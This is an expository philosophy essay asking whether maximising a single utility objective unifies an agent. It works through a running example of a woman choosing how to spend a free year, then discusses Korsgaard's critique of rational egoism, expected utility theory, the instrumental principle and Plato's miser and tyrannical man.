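# Whether maximising a single utility objective yields a unified agent

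## What would it mean for one objective to unify an agent?

An agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person or, on many accounts, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Most agents have more goals than they can reach. People want a career, a family, leisure and the good opinion of their friends, and because they cannot fully have all of these, they sometimes work against themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that a long tradition, including Plato, compares such a person to a state whose citizens disagree. An agent is unified, roughly, when its wants, choices and actions cohere as those of a single agent.

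An old proposal for unifying an agent is to put all its desires under a single objective, usually happiness or "utility", and maximise it. Immanuel Kant described happiness as the idea in which "all inclinations unite in one sum", though he did not regard this as the whole of practical reason. Economists later gave the proposal a mathematical form, which artificial intelligence researchers adopted. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents the utility maximiser as one of two standard pictures of an agent. It is hard to say whether maximising one objective unifies an agent, partly because "utility" and "unified" each have several meanings.

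### Nadia's free year

Suppose Nadia has a year free and three desires about how to spend it. She wants to take a research post abroad, care for her father, and keep her place in a string quartet. The desire for the post has strength 6 and the other two have strength 4 each. The post would keep her out of the country all year, so it rules out both of the others. She can easily combine caring for her father and playing in the quartet.

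If strengths can be added, the post gives her 6 and the other two together give her 8. In *The Myth of Egoism*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) uses the phrase "maximum compossible set" for the group of desires with the greatest combined weight that a person can satisfy together ("compossible" means jointly possible). Nadia's strongest desire is not in the set. As Korsgaard points out, the weights that go into the calculation do not determine the ranking that comes out of it, and a very strong desire may have to give way for the sake of the total.

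However, the sum depends on the scale. Subtracting 3 from each strength leaves the post at 3 and the other two at 1 each. The order of the desires and the gaps between them are unchanged, but the post now outweighs care and quartet combined, by 3 to 2. Order and gaps are therefore not enough for this kind of addition. Strengths, like lengths, would also need a true zero, which here would mean no desire at all.

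Addition also works only if satisfying one desire doesn't change how much satisfying the others is worth. A year of nursing might leave Nadia too tired to enjoy rehearsals, and care and quartet together might then be worth 5 to her, less than the post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that adding up the values of separate aspects of an option requires strong assumptions of independence, which rule out this kind of interaction.

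### From wanting to willing

A desire, as I use the term here, is a psychological pull towards something. It has a strength, and it precedes any decision about whether to act on it. Philosophers disagree about what this pull is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to take whatever actions one believes will bring about the desired thing. Rival theories identify it with a disposition to feel pleasure, with the thing's seeming good, or with a tendency to keep noticing reasons in its favour. Each theory explains a desire's strength differently.

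Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that none of these accounts is the single right one. On this view, a desire's strength can be measured by how intensely a person feels it, how highly she values its object, how powerfully it moves her to act, how long it persists or how often it recurs, and these measures can rank the same desires differently. Nadia may think of the post ten times a day, while her wish to look after her father seldom crosses her mind but has survived years of quarrels. Which desire is stronger depends on the measure, and Burdman holds that only practical considerations can favour one measure over another. Nadia's figures of 6, 4 and 4 make sense once somebody has picked a measure and stuck to it.

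An end is something an agent has decided to bring about. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that to will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and so to use the means to it, whereas a person can desire something without doing anything about it. Nadia desires all three things. If she settles on care and the quartet, those become her ends, and she has to write to the institute and fit rehearsals around her father's appointments, though she may still want the post just as much.

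Nadia seems to will the maximum compossible set only if she adopts it, by deciding to let the total govern what she does. We can't say that care and the quartet are what she "really" wanted all along, because she really wants the post too, which is why there was something to work out. Nor would it help to give her a further desire for the greatest total satisfaction, since that would be a fourth desire with a strength of its own, and it would have to compete with the post like the others. She can use the calculation to find out what her decision requires, but she still has to make the decision, and she can still ask why she should go by the total. Korsgaard thinks the usual answers to that question fail.

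### Preference and utility

A preference compares two things, whereas Nadia can want the post without comparing it to anything. Her preference may also go against her strongest desire, since she may prefer care and the quartet together to the post while wanting the post more than she wants either one alone. Korsgaard therefore objects to calling the inputs to the calculation "preferences", because the word already suggests the ranking that the calculation was supposed to produce.

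A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When the outcome of an act is uncertain, decision theorists calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The basic rule of expected utility theory, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility". An agent whose choices always follow this rule is an expected-utility maximiser.

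Suppose the quartet is thinking of replacing Nadia, and she must answer the institute before she hears the quartet's decision. If she stays, she has a 60 per cent chance of having both care and quartet (utility 8) and a 40 per cent chance of having only care (utility 4). The post is certain and has utility 6.

- Staying: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4
- Taking the post: 6

Under the rule, she should stay. But these utilities are the strengths from before, and the theory doesn't require her to use them. We usually infer a person's utilities from her preferences among gambles. Suppose we set the best outcome at 8 and the worst at 4, and ask Nadia how likely the best outcome must be before she is indifferent between a gamble on the two and the certain post. If she answers 50 per cent, the post has utility 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. If she were more cautious, she might require 75 per cent, which gives the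 post utility 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. She would have the same three desires, with the same strengths, and rank the outcomes in the same order, but she should now take the post, because 7 is more than 6.4.

The two Nadias show why we need to separate two meanings of "utility". In one sense, utility is an amount of something, such as pleasure, satisfaction or wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness. In the other sense, utility is an index that only records preferences. Both Nadias maximise expected utility in the index sense, but if 8, 6 and 4 are amounts of satisfaction, only the first also maximises expected satisfaction.

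Many economists assume that the numbers derived from a person's gambles measure how good the outcomes are for her. The philosopher John Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that conflating the two has misled economists for decades and has begun to mislead philosophers. The assumption implies that risk to a person's good is never in itself bad for her, which Broome finds implausible on its face. He allows that there is a theoretical case for the assumption, but it does not come from the definition of utility. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could just as well use the square of the scale and describe the person as maximising the expected value of its square root. John Harsanyi took the opposite view, that the numbers measure the importance people attach to their various needs and interests. Broome thinks Harsanyi was relying on what he took the word "utility" to mean.

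The difference matters a good deal for unity. "Nadia maximises utility" attributes a definite aim to her, which she may not have, if utility is an amount of satisfaction. If utility is an index, the sentence means only that her preferences are orderly enough for a function to represent them. Levine writes that, given certain axioms, a set of preferences "behaves as if" it were maximising an expected utility. Nadia could fit that description without ever having thought about her utility or caring about any one thing above all.

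### The rational egoist

The rational egoist takes the single objective most seriously, holding that reason directs each agent to maximise the satisfaction of his or her own desires. Korsgaard calls this rule the egoistic principle; it is also known as the principle of prudence. A rational egoist need not be selfish. Nadia wants her father to be well looked after, and that desire counts at its full weight of 4 even though it is for someone else's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. In one sense he did what he most wanted, but nobody would judge him the same way as a soldier who pushes a comrade onto the grenade. The encyclopedia reserves "rational egoism" for the view that one ought to maximise one's self-interest, and uses "instrumental theory" for the view that one ought to maximise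 the satisfaction of one's preferences, whatever they are for. The second view is closer to that of Korsgaard's egoist and is the one discussed here.

The rational egoist is not a hedonist either, someone whose only ultimate aim is pleasure. Korsgaard reports that John Rawls used to tell his students about a man leaving for war to whom the devil offers a choice. Either his family will thrive while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they thrive. In both cases he will forget the bargain. A hedonist would take the second offer, but this man wants his family to thrive, and only the first offer satisfies that desire. Similarly, Nadia wants her father to be cared for, and a comforting false report would not give her that.

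### Four kinds of unity

Suppose that Nadia follows the egoistic principle and stays at home. She might now be "unified" in any of four ways.

- Unity of choice: all of an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking. It is missing in a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will therefore pay ten cents for each of three swaps that leave her with the stamp she started with.
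- Unity of execution: the agent's actions do not undo one another. It is missing if Nadia promises the quartet a year of concerts in the morning and accepts the post abroad in the afternoon.
- Unity of authorship: actions come from the agent as a whole and not from a part that has won control. It is missing in an addict who takes the drug because a craving has overpowered his own judgement that he should not.
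- Unity over time: the agent's earlier and later selves pursue compatible ends. It is missing in a young man who spends the money that his older self will want for a pension.

Authorship is the hardest of the four to define. Korsgaard describes what a person would be like without it. If any passing temptation could divert her from an end, she would not be distinct from her impulses, and would be a "disunified heap of impulses". If she could stick to an end but never weighed one project against another, she would be "a mere heap of projects", each taking her over completely while it lasted. Korsgaard admits that the second idea is vague and that she is not perfectly happy with it, but it captures what worries people about the addict, whose problem need not be inconsistency.

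An addict may have a consistent ranking, putting the drug first every day for twenty years, skilfully organising his money and friendships around it, and never making two choices that conflict. He then has unity of choice and of execution, and his younger and older selves pursue the same thing, but he may still be acting on a craving against his own judgement. An agent can also have authorship without unity of execution. Nadia might commit herself wholeheartedly to her father and her quartet and then, because she keeps her diary badly, book a concert for the day of his operation. She might also have one consistent ranking in March and another in September, with the post at the bottom of the first and the top of the second.

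So a verdict on one kind of unity does not settle the others. A proof that consistent preferences have a utility function bears directly on choice, but applying it to authorship would take a further argument. Likewise, the objection that the egoist's will is not really one will can be sound even if the egoist never contradicts herself. In Nadia's case, the total of 8 is enough to rank her options for the year. But the total would be the same whether she weighed the three desires and decided to stay, or two weaker desires together overcame a stronger one without her deciding anything.

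## Does reason require us to maximise the satisfaction of our desires?

Nadia has found that staying at home gives her a total of 8 and the post only 6, but she can still ask why she should go by the total. The rational egoist answers that reason requires her to. Many economists accept some version of this answer, as do philosophers who try to justify morality by showing that it serves each person's own interests. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard argues that the answer is much harder to defend than they suppose.

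### The egoist's case

Anyone with many desires and limited time needs a way to settle conflicts among those desires. The egoist proposes a single ranking that settles every conflict. Each desire counts in proportion to its strength, so the egoist never has to dismiss one as unworthy, but a desire does not win just because it is the strongest.

The egoist also claims to assume very little. Nearly everyone accepts the instrumental principle, which is roughly that one should take the means to one's ends. What Korsgaard calls an "instrumental egoist" thinks that this is the only principle of practical reason and that egoism merely applies it to all of one's desires at once. On this view, Nadia's happiness is getting as much as she can of what she already wants, not a further end alongside care and the quartet. Many philosophers also hold that a practical reason must be able to motivate the person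 who has it, a requirement known as internalism. Moral principles have trouble meeting this requirement because some people do not care about morality. The egoistic principle seems to meet it easily, since it directs people to do what they most want.

In his sermons of 1726, the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler distinguished self-love, a general concern for one's own happiness, from "particular passions" for things such as food, praise, revenge or a friend's good. He argued that happiness consists in getting what these passions aim at, so if you take them away, "you leave self-love absolutely nothing at all to employ itself about". He was arguing against the view that people only ever pursue their own satisfaction. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, restates the argument as a dilemma. The view is incoherent if it means that people want nothing except happiness,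 because their happiness would then have nothing to consist in, and it is empty if it means that people aim at whatever they aim at.

A rational egoist can accept Butler's argument, since the egoistic principle starts from particular desires such as Nadia's concern for her father. Butler does rule out treating care, the quartet and the post as mere means to a single thing, satisfaction, but he does not show that any of our desires are unselfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who gets satisfaction from helping must want something other than satisfaction, but what she wants might be power over the people she helps.

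Immanuel Kant treated prudence as a requirement of reason in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), placing it between rules of skill and the commands of morality. His example is a man with gout who can enjoy himself now or protect his health. Kant thought that all inclinations unite in the idea of happiness, but that nobody can form a definite idea of the sum, so a single inclination toward a definite pleasure can outweigh it. The man indulges himself, reasoning that the happiness "supposed to lie in health" may never come. Kant adds that the man still has a duty to promote his own happiness, at least indirectly, because discontented people are more easily tempted to do wrong.

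Korsgaard finds the example muddled. If the man has good reason to doubt that health will make him happy, neither prudence nor the duty forbids the treat. She suspects that Kant had in mind a man making excuses. Still, the example shows that Kant thought people could resist prudence when it frustrates an inclination, and anyone who regards prudence as a requirement has to allow for that.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held it to be self-evident that a reasonable person aims at his own good on the whole. He measured this good in pleasure, not in satisfied desires. He found it equally evident that one should promote the good of everyone, and he could not show which principle should give way when they conflict. Shaver writes in *The Decline of Egoism* that Sidgwick saw egoism as important and undefeated.

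### What the means-end principle leaves out

Korsgaard first argues against the idea that egoism adds nothing to the means-end principle. That principle requires Nadia to take the means to her ends, but it does not determine what her ends should be. So it cannot require her to make the greatest total satisfaction of her desires her end, or to prefer that total to the post. If she decides on the post and writes to the institute, she has fully complied with the principle.

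The egoist may reply that the total consists of things Nadia already wants. Korsgaard compares this reply to John Stuart Mill's argument that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the sum of everyone's happiness is a good to everyone taken together. If a farmer adds one acre to another, the larger field still contains both. A maximum is different, because reaching it may mean giving up some of the parts. The greatest total happiness may require one person to sacrifice his own, and Nadia's total of 8 does not include the post. The means-end principle does not require her to stay at home merely because doing so gives her more of what she wants overall.

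Korsgaard thinks people confuse the principle of taking the means to one's ends with the principle of maximising satisfaction because they rely on two false assumptions, usually without noticing. One is that deliberation uncovers what a person "really" wants. Suppose a woman mistakes white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives. Her friends can truly say that she doesn't really want to drink it. The instrumental egoist has to say, in the same way, that a heroin addict doesn't really want heroin, and that a husband about to wreck his marriage with an affair doesn't really want the affair. If people really wanted only what was consistent with their happiness, no particular desire could conflict with their overall satisfaction, and the two principles would be the same.

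Korsgaard calls this, as a psychological theory, "not only false but hilarious". The woman who wants vodka is wrong about what is in her glass, whereas the addict wants heroin and knows that he has it. People who say that he doesn't really want it probably mean that it is irrational for him to want it. But that is a judgement about what his ends should be, and it doesn't follow from the means-end principle. In her view, people deliberate to work out what they ought to want, rather than to find out what they wanted all along.

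The other assumption is that principles of reason only describe how certain judgements affect people. On this view, "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" means that you would be moved to go if you understood what was at stake. Korsgaard objects that this turns advice into prediction, as in "he left the office an hour ago, so he ought to be home by now". If he isn't home, something has gone wrong, but he need not have been unreasonable. The view also gives us no way to tell principles of reason from other regularities in human behaviour. Even if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, reason would not require them to.

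Someone who makes both assumptions must deny that anyone ever knowingly violates the egoistic principle, and must say that an addict, for example, has miscalculated. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that a principle can be a requirement only if people are able to violate it. So if all imprudence is error, as this egoist claims, prudence cannot be a requirement.

Kant's account does not solve the problem. He claimed that all human beings have happiness as an end "by a natural necessity", and that prudence requires them to take the means to it. Korsgaard asks whether he meant that they necessarily will happiness or that they necessarily desire it. If they necessarily will it, they are not free to choose their ends, as Kant elsewhere insists they are. If they only desire it, they have not committed themselves to the means. It does not follow in either case that happiness should come before their other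 ends. By 1797 Kant was arguing that people cannot have a duty to seek their own happiness, because they unavoidably seek it. Korsgaard notes that the same argument would also rule out the imperative of prudence.

### The fear of the drill

The egoist can instead give up both assumptions and treat prudence as a principle in its own right. Korsgaard holds that such a principle must describe something the mind does. A person might believe P, believe that if P then Q, and believe Q, without connecting the three. She reasons only if she concludes Q from the first two. Similarly, a person acts on a desire, in the full sense, only if she takes it as a reason. If the desire simply caused her body to move, she would not have willed anything.

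A man with a bad tooth is afraid of the drill. Fear is his strongest feeling at the moment, but an untreated tooth will spoil his sleep, his meals and his work, so according to the egoistic principle he should go to the dentist. Korsgaard argues that his desire to avoid the toothache can't move him to go, because if it were strong enough, he would not have been tempted to stay at home. An egoist who insists that it was strong enough all along has gone back to appealing to "real" desires. Korsgaard concludes that the man must be moved by the thought that going is better for him overall. In the same way, someone who would rather be at the beach can be moved to help his neighbour paint a house by the thought that he promised to. Kant called this being motivated by pure practical reason. Egoists usually regard it as an extravagance of Kantian ethics, but if Korsgaard is right, they also need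 it to explain how anyone can follow the egoistic principle.

A defender of desire might say that the man pictures the toothache vividly until he fears it more than the drill, or that several weaker desires combine to overcome the stronger one. This probably happens on many visits to the dentist. But the egoist thinks the man ought to go even if he pictures the toothache and still fears the drill more. In that case, only the thought of his overall good could move him to go, if anything could.

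Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, would accept that perhaps nothing can get the man to the dentist. In this account, acting rationally essentially means looking after the things one cares about as well as one can, whether or not people are ever moved to do so. Our falling short of this ideal does not count against it. The man would therefore have a reason to go even if nothing could motivate him to. This blocks Korsgaard's step from egoism to pure practical reason by rejecting internalism, which was supposed to be one of egoism's advantages over morality.

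### Declaring the maximum to be the good

In a stronger form of the Kantian view, principles of reason describe what it is to will anything at all. Korsgaard thinks this doesn't help the egoist, since a person can will something without aiming at her greatest satisfaction. That leaves the egoist with realism, the view that some things simply are good and that practical reason aims at them as theoretical reason aims at truth.

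A realist egoist has to explain why the greatest total of satisfaction is good. One explanation is that satisfying any desire is good, but then taking the post would be good as well. Another is that the total is good because Nadia wants it, but she also wants the post. Either way, she has a reason to pursue each, and Korsgaard argues that she needs a further reason to put the total first. Saying that more satisfaction is better, and that 8 is more than 6, doesn't supply that reason, because Nadia also wants the post itself, which chamber music can't give her.

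This step is open to question, because people don't usually need a further reason to do what they have most reason to do. If satisfying a desire is good in proportion to its strength, Nadia's reasons for staying may outweigh her reason for going. But this objection works only if the strengths of her desires measure the strengths of her reasons, which Korsgaard disputes in the second half of the lecture.

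The egoist can still claim that only the maximum compossible set, together with the things in it, is good. This allows that the addict really wants heroin and that people can be knowingly imprudent. But it also implies that the post, Nadia's strongest desire, is not good for her at all. Although the egoist began by building the good out of ordinary desires, he can no longer say that the set is good because it contains most of what Nadia wants, since wanting something no longer makes it good. Korsgaard concedes that the position is "logically unassailable", but adds that the same is true of all dogmatic positions.

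### Balancing without egoism

Korsgaard thinks much of egoism's appeal comes from what she calls the requirement of balancing, which is not itself egoistic. A person has many projects, including causes, friendships and principles as well as goals, and whenever she pursues one she has to consider the effect on the rest. This is why inefficiency is a fault. If the quartet wastes an afternoon arguing about tempo, Nadia loses an afternoon with her father. Korsgaard thinks balancing also helps to unify a person's will. It does not imply that the good one pursues is particularly one's own, so the egoist has to add that claim.

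One way to bring self-interest into the balancing of desires is to say that the desires are the person's own. But everybody's desires are their own. Moran thinks that egoists constantly confuse the person who has a desire with the object of the desire. Bernard Williams proposed a stricter test, which puts the desire in the form "I want that ..." and checks whether "I" appears again in what follows. Korsgaard replies that this picks out something closer to narcissism. A man so remorseful that he wants to suffer passes the test, and so does a researcher who wants to be the person who cures cancer, even if she never benefits from the cure.

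If people had only self-regarding desires, balancing them would always favour the agent, but this would be a fact about psychology, not a requirement of reason. The evidence is against people having only such desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people who feel strong empathy help only to relieve their own distress. These people helped just as much when they could easily escape the distress without helping, and when they believed that nobody would find out if they refused. Since people also want things for others, the egoist would have to explain why reason favours desires about oneself, however strong the other desires are. Most egoists do not attempt this, and social scientists in particular insist that any desire may go into the calculation.

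Then maximising satisfaction must be what makes the calculation egoistic. "Satisfaction" can mean two things. Suppose a painter wants the Metropolitan Museum to hang her picture. Her desire is objectively satisfied if the museum hangs it, even if she never finds out. She has subjective satisfaction if she believes the picture is hanging there and is pleased about it.

Aiming at subjective satisfaction at least looks egoistic, but John Rawls's story about the soldier and the devil shows what is wrong with it. The soldier would get more subjective satisfaction from the bargain in which his family suffers but he hears that they are thriving. The news would please him only because he cares how they actually are, so it makes no sense for him to care more about being pleased than about them. Korsgaard says that someone who consistently cared more about feeling satisfied than about the facts could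 literally go mad, by losing touch with reality.

Objective satisfaction avoids this problem but does not come in amounts. Even if there were a clear way to count desires, nobody thinks a person should satisfy ten whims instead of the one desire she has built her life around. So the egoist needs to weight the desires before maximising anything.

### Where the weights come from

Korsgaard argues that the weights must come either from reasons or from psychology, and that both are bad for the egoist.

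If the weights come from reasons, the weight of the quartet could be the amount it contributes to Nadia's happiness. But the calculation was supposed to determine what her happiness consists in, so it can't start from there. The weight could instead be how good a reason she has to keep playing, judged by everything that bears on the matter, including friendship and morality. That makes sense, but it is just balancing reasons to find out what she has most reason to do.

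Balancing reasons need not involve maximising. Some reasons may hold only under certain conditions, and others may have absolute priority. Suppose Nadia promised her father that she would not leave him this year, and that such a promise takes priority over every consideration of career or pleasure. Then she should stay even if the case for taking the post has a strength of 60. Maximising is the right way to balance reasons only if they are all amounts of one common quantity.

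If the weights come from psychology, they must be something like the intensity of Nadia's desires. The pleasure she would feel on getting each thing is a more obvious measure, but how pleased she would be should depend on how much the thing matters to her, so her pleasure can't determine how much it matters. David Hume assumed that every passion gives a satisfaction "proportioned to its force and violence", but the egoist can use intensity without that assumption.

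Measuring desires by their intensity gives a distinctively egoistic principle, but the egoist can then no longer claim to be neutral about what goes into the calculation. The calculation would give a great deal of weight to a craving and hardly any to a promise that Nadia takes seriously but feels little about. Korsgaard concludes that the principle cannot be separated from the introspective psychology of the eighteenth-century British empiricists who invented it. She quotes Nietzsche's joke that man does not pursue happiness and "only the Englishman does that". The egoist would also have to choose among measures of a desire's strength, which can rank the same desires differently.

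Fehige willingly accepts this side of the dilemma. He holds that to desire something is roughly to be disposed to feel pleasure when one fully pictures it, or displeasure when one pictures its absence, and that the stronger the feeling, the stronger the desire. A child who revels in the thought of a new bicycle thereby desires one. If he neither revelled in the thought nor was disposed to, he would only be behaving in ways that get him a bicycle. Fehige argues that rival definitions cannot explain why desires give us reasons. If someone asks whether it was wise to buy a Rembrandt, "yes, for I had a tendency to" is a bizarre answer, but "yes, for I had set my heart on it" is not. People can still want things other than pleasure on this account, since a person can be pleased by the thought of flowers growing on his grave.

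So Fehige would not see the theory's dependence on introspective psychology as a problem. This answers the charge of false neutrality, because the theory never claims to be neutral. But it does not explain why a promise should count only as much as Nadia feels about it, and it will not persuade people who think that promises bind even those who feel nothing.

### Starting from preferences

Decision theorists can avoid the question about weights by starting from Nadia's all-things-considered preference, which she reaches after taking account of her desires, her promises and anything else that matters to her. Her utilities, in the index sense, merely record this preference.

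In *Rational Preference*, Dreier (1996) considers whether decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality. Dreier is sympathetic to the Humean view that a person's reasons ultimately depend on what that person wants or values, and argues that if this view is right, decision theory must play a very large part in the Humean account. The difficulty is that "utility" and "preference" have no agreed interpretation. "Utility" might simply mean profit when predicting how a corporation will behave, but that meaning is hardly adequate for a theory of how people should choose.

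Starting from preferences avoids the dilemma about weights, because the theory takes no weights as inputs. It also avoids the objection that the means-end principle does not favour the maximum, since "maximising utility" now means acting on one's preferences, not pursuing a goal that competes with them. But the resulting theory is no longer egoism. As Morris and Ripstein put it in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, the interests in this theory belong to a self but need not be interests in oneself. A person who wants to set up just institutions has reasons to act on that preference, as anyone else has reasons to act on theirs. Nor does the theory require Nadia to satisfy as much desire as possible. If she prefers the post after considering everything, the post has the higher utility, and the theory gives no grounds for objecting that 4 and 4 make 8. It requires her preferences to be consistent,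 which constrains how she balances her projects.

Preferences must also be more than a record of what people choose. Buchak observes in *Decision Theory* that philosophers bring two questions to the subject: how people ought to act, and what their actions reveal about their minds. Some economists have defined preference as whatever a person's choices reveal, which may help with the second question but makes the first impossible to answer. The economist Amartya Sen complained that under this definition, anyone who is consistent can hardly avoid maximising their own utility.

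Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further, arguing that they cannot avoid it at all. Arnold visits a spa where each room costs a dollar. He pays for the Jacuzzi, the sauna, the pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. He has paid to end up where he started, like the stamp collector with circular preferences, but he has done nothing irrational, because he wanted to spend some time in each room. Someone who looks only at behaviour could not tell him from the collector. So if preference is nothing more than choice, nobody can choose wrongly, and decision theory cannot give advice.

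### What a Humean can give up

Hubin was replying to Korsgaard's earlier *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), in which she argues that the means-end principle depends on another principle. Unless some principle directs us to adopt certain ends, nothing can require us to take the means to them. Her challenge to the Humean is similar to the one in the lecture. If people's ends are whatever they actually pursue, they cannot fail to pursue them. If their ends are what they "really" want, the Humean needs a principle that people ought to pursue what they really want.

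Hubin agrees that a standard nobody could fall short of would be trivial, and compares it to the king's order in *The Little Prince* that the sun set when it is already due to set. But Humeans can distinguish a person's ends from her conduct. Suppose Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She avoids every quarrel to achieve this, when she needs to stand up for herself. Korsgaard could call this a simple mistake, like drinking vinegar after mistaking it for vodka, and Hubin himself says that it need not show Amelia to be irrational. In a more telling version of the case, Amelia knows that the relationship is hopeless but keeps giving it time and effort that she needs for ends she could achieve. She falls short by her own standards, and a Humean can say so without denying that she wants the relationship.

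Hubin denies that the missing principle has to exist, and he draws a comparison with law. According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a statute is valid if it passes the tests laid down by the legal system's basic rule. The basic rule is itself neither valid nor invalid, but people accept it, just as they once accepted the metre bar in Paris as the standard of length without asking whether it was correct. Hubin sees a person's ultimate ends in the same way, as brute facts about her that are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. To call an action "rationally advisable" is to say that it is suitably related to those facts.

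Hubin's definition of "advisable" blocks Korsgaard's demand for a further reason to pursue one's ends. If Nadia asks why it is advisable to do what best promotes her ends, the answer is that "advisable" here means just that. But Hubin admits that advisability in this sense does not settle what anyone should do, and he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons it gives them. The rational egoist wanted a requirement of reason but gets only one standard among others for judging actions. Applying that standard also requires a measure of what best promotes Nadia's ends, so the question of how to weight them comes up again.

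Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, goes further and denies that reason requires us even to take the means to our ends. Finlay holds that a genuine requirement of reason must be possible to violate and so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. If reason required us to take the necessary means to whatever we desire, a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and could get one only by stealing it, would be required to steal. Surely reason does not command that. Amending the requirement so that he must either take the means or give up the desire does not help, because someone who longs for world peace, and believes that it could come about only through the slaughter of half the world's population, need not stop longing for it. Kantians therefore restrict the requirement to ends that a person wills, but Finlay replies that nobody has explained willing in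 a way that lets the requirement pass both tests.

If Finlay is right, Korsgaard cannot treat the means-end principle as a secure requirement and fault egoism for going beyond it. But the instrumental egoist can't rely on the principle either. This would not have troubled Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". On that view, Nadia would violate no requirement of reason by taking the post, even if she knew staying would be better for her.

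### Sidgwick's intuition

Sidgwick's position survives most of Korsgaard's argument because he relied on neither of the claims she attacks, that prudence follows from the means-end principle or that people really want only what is good for them. He thought prudence was self-evident, which is more or less the position she calls dogmatic, but he would deny that this discredits it. Every justification has to stop somewhere, and Korsgaard herself says her argument does not show egoism to be incoherent.

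Sidgwick counted a principle as self-evident only if it was clear, withstood careful reflection, was consistent with other self-evident principles and commanded agreement among competent judges. Prudence does not easily meet the consistency condition, because he was equally convinced that one should promote the good of everyone. The intuition also seems most plausible when it concerns a person's good in general, and it is much less evident that Nadia's good consists in satisfying whichever set of desires has the greatest combined intensity. In any case, an egoist who appeals to intuition can no longer claim to assume less than the moralist does.

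Philosophers after Sidgwick soon lost interest in egoism. Shaver thinks most of their arguments against it were poor, but he defends one, which he calls the "grounds objection". It holds that facts other than the agent's self-interest can give reasons to act and sometimes make an action right. If Nadia sits with her father because he is frightened before his operation, the reason to do so seems to be that he is frightened, not that it will increase her total satisfaction, even if it will.

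Prudence could still be a requirement of some kind. Skorupski (2001) argues that practical reason in a broad sense includes many principles, including prudence, and that other considerations can defeat each of them. In a narrow sense, it has a single principle that nothing can defeat, which is to assess what is good impartially. Reason does not simply require Nadia to maximise the satisfaction of her own desires in either sense. In the broad sense, prudence may give her a reason to stay at home, but if she had already promised the institute that she would come, the promise might outweigh it.

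## Is a person ruled by one objective a single will?

Even if reason does not require Nadia to maximise the satisfaction of her desires, she might still decide to do so, hoping that it would at least give her one will. Plato thought that a person could organise his whole life around one objective and still not be one person. He describes a miser who lives for money and a man ruled by a single lust, and Korsgaard draws on Plato's account of such characters in her theory of action.

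### The miser and the tyrannical man

Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, divides the soul into three parts. Reason works out what is good, spirit seeks honour and feels shame, and appetite wants food, drink, sex and the money that buys them. Any part can rule the others, as one class can rule a city, but Plato thinks only reason is fit to do so. Books 8 and 9 describe four kinds of person ruled by something else, each worse than the last. The timocratic man lives for honour, the oligarchic man for money, the democratic man for whatever he happens to want at the time, and the tyrannical man for an overpowering lust.

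The oligarchic man grows up admiring his father, a man of high standing, until a court ruins the father on false charges. Poor and frightened, the son stops letting the love of honour rule his soul and puts appetite in charge, with reason and spirit as its slaves. Reason may think only about how to turn a little money into a lot, and spirit may admire only wealth and the wealthy. The young man works hard, saves, spends only on necessities, and wins the respect of most people who know him.

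The miser's single objective does not unify him. Socrates says that he is in a way two men. He has plenty of other appetites, which he has never persuaded or tamed by argument but holds down by force, because he is terrified of losing what he owns. They come out when he can indulge them without losing anything himself, as when he is the guardian of orphans or is spending other people's money. The oligarchic city has the same fault. It is a city of the rich and a city of the poor, living in one place and plotting against each other, and its rulers go to war with a small army because they dare not arm the poor. The miser likewise uses only a few of his resources in any contest for honour, so he usually loses but stays rich.

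Johnstone (2020) argues in *Plato on the Enslavement of Reason* that a part of the soul can rule by winning a particular struggle or by settling what the person values overall, and that appetite rules the miser in the second way. His reason still gives him desires to do what he thinks best, but it has to treat wealth as the best thing. On this reading the miser believes in his objective, unlike the addict who takes the drug against his own judgement. His ranking of options may also be perfectly consistent. He is still divided, because only fear keeps his other appetites in check.

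The tyrannical man has a fiercer ruler but much less order in his soul. Plato thinks that everyone has some lawless appetites, which surface in dreams while reason is asleep. Bad company plants a ruling passion in this man's soul, a "monstrous winged drone", which kills or drives out whatever decent opinions and desires he has left. He then does awake what he used to do only in dreams. The passion does not discipline his other appetites. New ones spring up beside it every day and night, and they all cost money, so he runs through his income, borrows, robs his parents, and then turns to burglary and plundering temples.

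Plato says that such a man "never tastes freedom", even though he may look as if he does exactly what he wants. Plato explains this by comparing the soul with a city, where a tyrant can do as he likes without the city doing what it wants. Likewise, the soul under a tyrant, taken as a whole, is "least capable of doing what she desires" and is full of trouble and remorse. In book 1, Socrates had already said that injustice makes a man incapable of action "because he is not at unity with himself".

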